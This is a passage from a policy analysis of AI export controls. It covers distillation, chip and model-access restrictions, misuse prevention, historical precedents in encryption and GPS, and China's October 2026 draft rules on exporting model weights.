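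Reinsch advises speeding up American progress instead of slowing China's. In the model, giving American developers 10 per cent more computing power adds about three weeks to the lead, as much as cutting China's computing power by 9 per cent. Faster progress also gives Americans better models, which a ban doesn't. But if Chinese developers can copy part of each new advance, some of the extra progress helps them too. Reinsch's general pessimism also seems too strong for AI chips in a shortage, when an American buyer is waiting for almost every chip that China doesn't get.

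### How chip controls and model bans affect each other

Distillation lets a Chinese developer use American models in place of some of its own chips. Suppose it loses 30 per cent of its chips, which delays it by 2.7 months. If training on American models' answers lets it build an equally good model with 20 per cent less computing power, it has 0.7/0.8, or 87.5 per cent, as much effective computing power as before. Its delay falls to one month, and an effective ban on access would restore the full 2.7 months. The 20 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows how access to models can cancel much of the effect of a chip control.

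A small distillation project, such as fine-tuning an existing model on a few thousand examples, needs so few chips that no chip control could stop it. Serving a model to millions of people requires far more chips. Chip controls therefore do little to stop a rival from copying an ability, but they can limit how widely the rival sells that ability and how much it earns to fund its next model.

Relaxing one control can undermine the other. If the United States sells China more chips, Chinese developers can do more with the answers they have already collected from American models. If it tightens the chip controls but leaves model access open, developers have a stronger reason to distil American models. The November rule on rented chips probably increased that incentive. A Chinese laboratory could also weaken the chip controls by using American models to find methods that save computing power.

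Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues for layered controls because chips are no longer a permanent bottleneck, since developers can get more from the same hardware through better algorithms and model designs. It proposes limits on the computing power available for training, controls on who can query a model, what they can ask and how many queries they can make, and identity checks on cloud customers. Evading all three at once would be much harder than evading one or two.

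Layers make sense where a rival can switch from one route to another. But each layer also turns away some honest customers or makes them prove who they are. That burden may be worth it if the layer blocks an otherwise open route, but another check on a route already closed adds little delay. Chatham House also warns that layers work only if allies share them, since a rival will look for gaps between national rules. The proposal does not estimate how much delay each layer would add.

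### Preventing misuse

A government may restrict a model because someone could use it to attack a hospital or make a weapon. That risk can justify the restriction even if the lead stays the same or shrinks. Graylin and Rosenwasser reject export controls as a way to stay ahead, but accept that a model's dangerous hacking ability could be a reason to impose them.

Such a restriction delays rivals only until a similar model appears elsewhere. At the current lag, it might take four to eight months for a Chinese developer to publish one that anyone can download. McGuire guessed in June that open models would match Mythos in about eight months.

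A longer lead makes a misuse restriction more effective because it gives defenders more time to repair software. McGuire thinks AI could eventually favour defence in computer security. He worries more about biology, because governments can't distribute physical defences as fast as software updates.

A ban by nationality is a poor way to stop misuse. In 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to target about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the group used ordinary commercial accounts and that nationality rules are hard to enforce on individual accounts. A ban on foreigners would mainly have removed honest users, including people who defend networks in allied countries. Monitoring account activity and giving vetted defenders early access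 would protect better against this kind of misuse.

CEPA argues that the June ban was irrelevant even as a security measure, because much commercial software already has exploitable flaws and the added risk was hypothetical. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that AI-run attacks have so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords. But both observations are about past attacks, and a model that finds unknown flaws could change what attackers do. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that improvised measures will be harder for governments to rely on as they face future AI risks.

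One alternative is to apply the same safety test to every model. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposes that independent auditors check models before release for risks involving hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. American websites and cloud companies could host a Chinese open-weight model only if it passed. This would reduce misuse without sorting customers by nationality, and it would not be designed to favor either country. People could still download a failed model from a server abroad.

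### Encryption and satellite navigation

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers published the underlying mathematics, programmers shared working software, and American companies lobbied to sell their products abroad. The government had largely lifted the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson that export controls work poorly on anything people can copy at almost no cost.

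That lesson applies well to open-weight models and published training methods. It applies less to closed models, because customers never receive a copy. Encryption software also ran on ordinary computers, whereas a frontier model needs expensive hardware even after someone has copied its weights. The precedent is therefore a better argument against controlling published models than against controlling chips.

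Satellite navigation shows how dependence on another country's system can lead countries to build their own. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that even allies paid for duplicate systems because they couldn't fully trust American assurances.

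Frontier AI is harder to duplicate than a satellite navigation system. A navigation system stays useful for many years, but a frontier developer has to pay for a better and much more expensive model every year or so. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country besides the United States and China is on a credible path to building such models independently. Allies who want a substitute today can download a Chinese model. The US government also didn't charge civilians for GPS, so losing those users didn't reduce the money for better satellites, but an AI developer that loses customers has less to spend on its next model.

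### China's plans to restrict its own models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) says Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended the talks. According to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*, officials considered restricting open-weight models as well as closed ones and making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law. They also worried that Mythos could find flaws in software China depends on.

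The draft that followed on 16 October was narrower. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that it would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of models that meet any of three conditions:

- the developer used at least 10^26 operations to train the model;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- the model ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities.

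Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's analysis, also treats these conditions as alternatives. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, suggests that a model must also have been trained on "important data", which is data that could harm national security or the economy if leaked. The law firm's reading would cover more models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, meets the size condition. None of the Chinese training runs that Epoch had estimated by January 2026 came close to 10^26 operations, so the size and ranking conditions would probably matter more at first.

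The draft exempts technology that is already public, including published weights, and lets foreigners use Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces. It would require a licence to install a covered model on computers abroad, although a Chinese company that uses its own foreign data centre might get one automatically. Like the abandoned American Diffusion Framework, which had the same 10^26 threshold, the draft mainly controls who holds the weights, whereas the June order against Anthropic mainly restricted who could use the model.

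It isn't clear whether a developer could still publish a new top model freely. The exemption covers weights already in the public domain, and the ministry offers automatic licences for open-source exports, which suggests that a first release might need approval. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects uncertainty for Indian companies that rely on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. American companies could lose too. MacCarthy lists Airbnb, Perplexity and DoorDash among those that use Chinese models.

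A Chinese limit on new open weights would hardly delay America's leading developers, who build their own models. It might reduce the cost of American model restrictions, because foreign customers worried about Washington would have a less reliable alternative. Jamison called Beijing's approach a misstep that Washington could exploit. He wrote three months before the draft appeared, and the draft's exemptions leave Chinese companies much more room to win foreign customers than he expected.

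The ministry took comments until 15 November. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the limits as proposed. Since 16 October, however, Chinese companies have had to register with the ministry before licensing the listed technologies, including model weights, abroad. Anyone who has already downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments that depend on such models to store the weights and maintain the hardware to run them.
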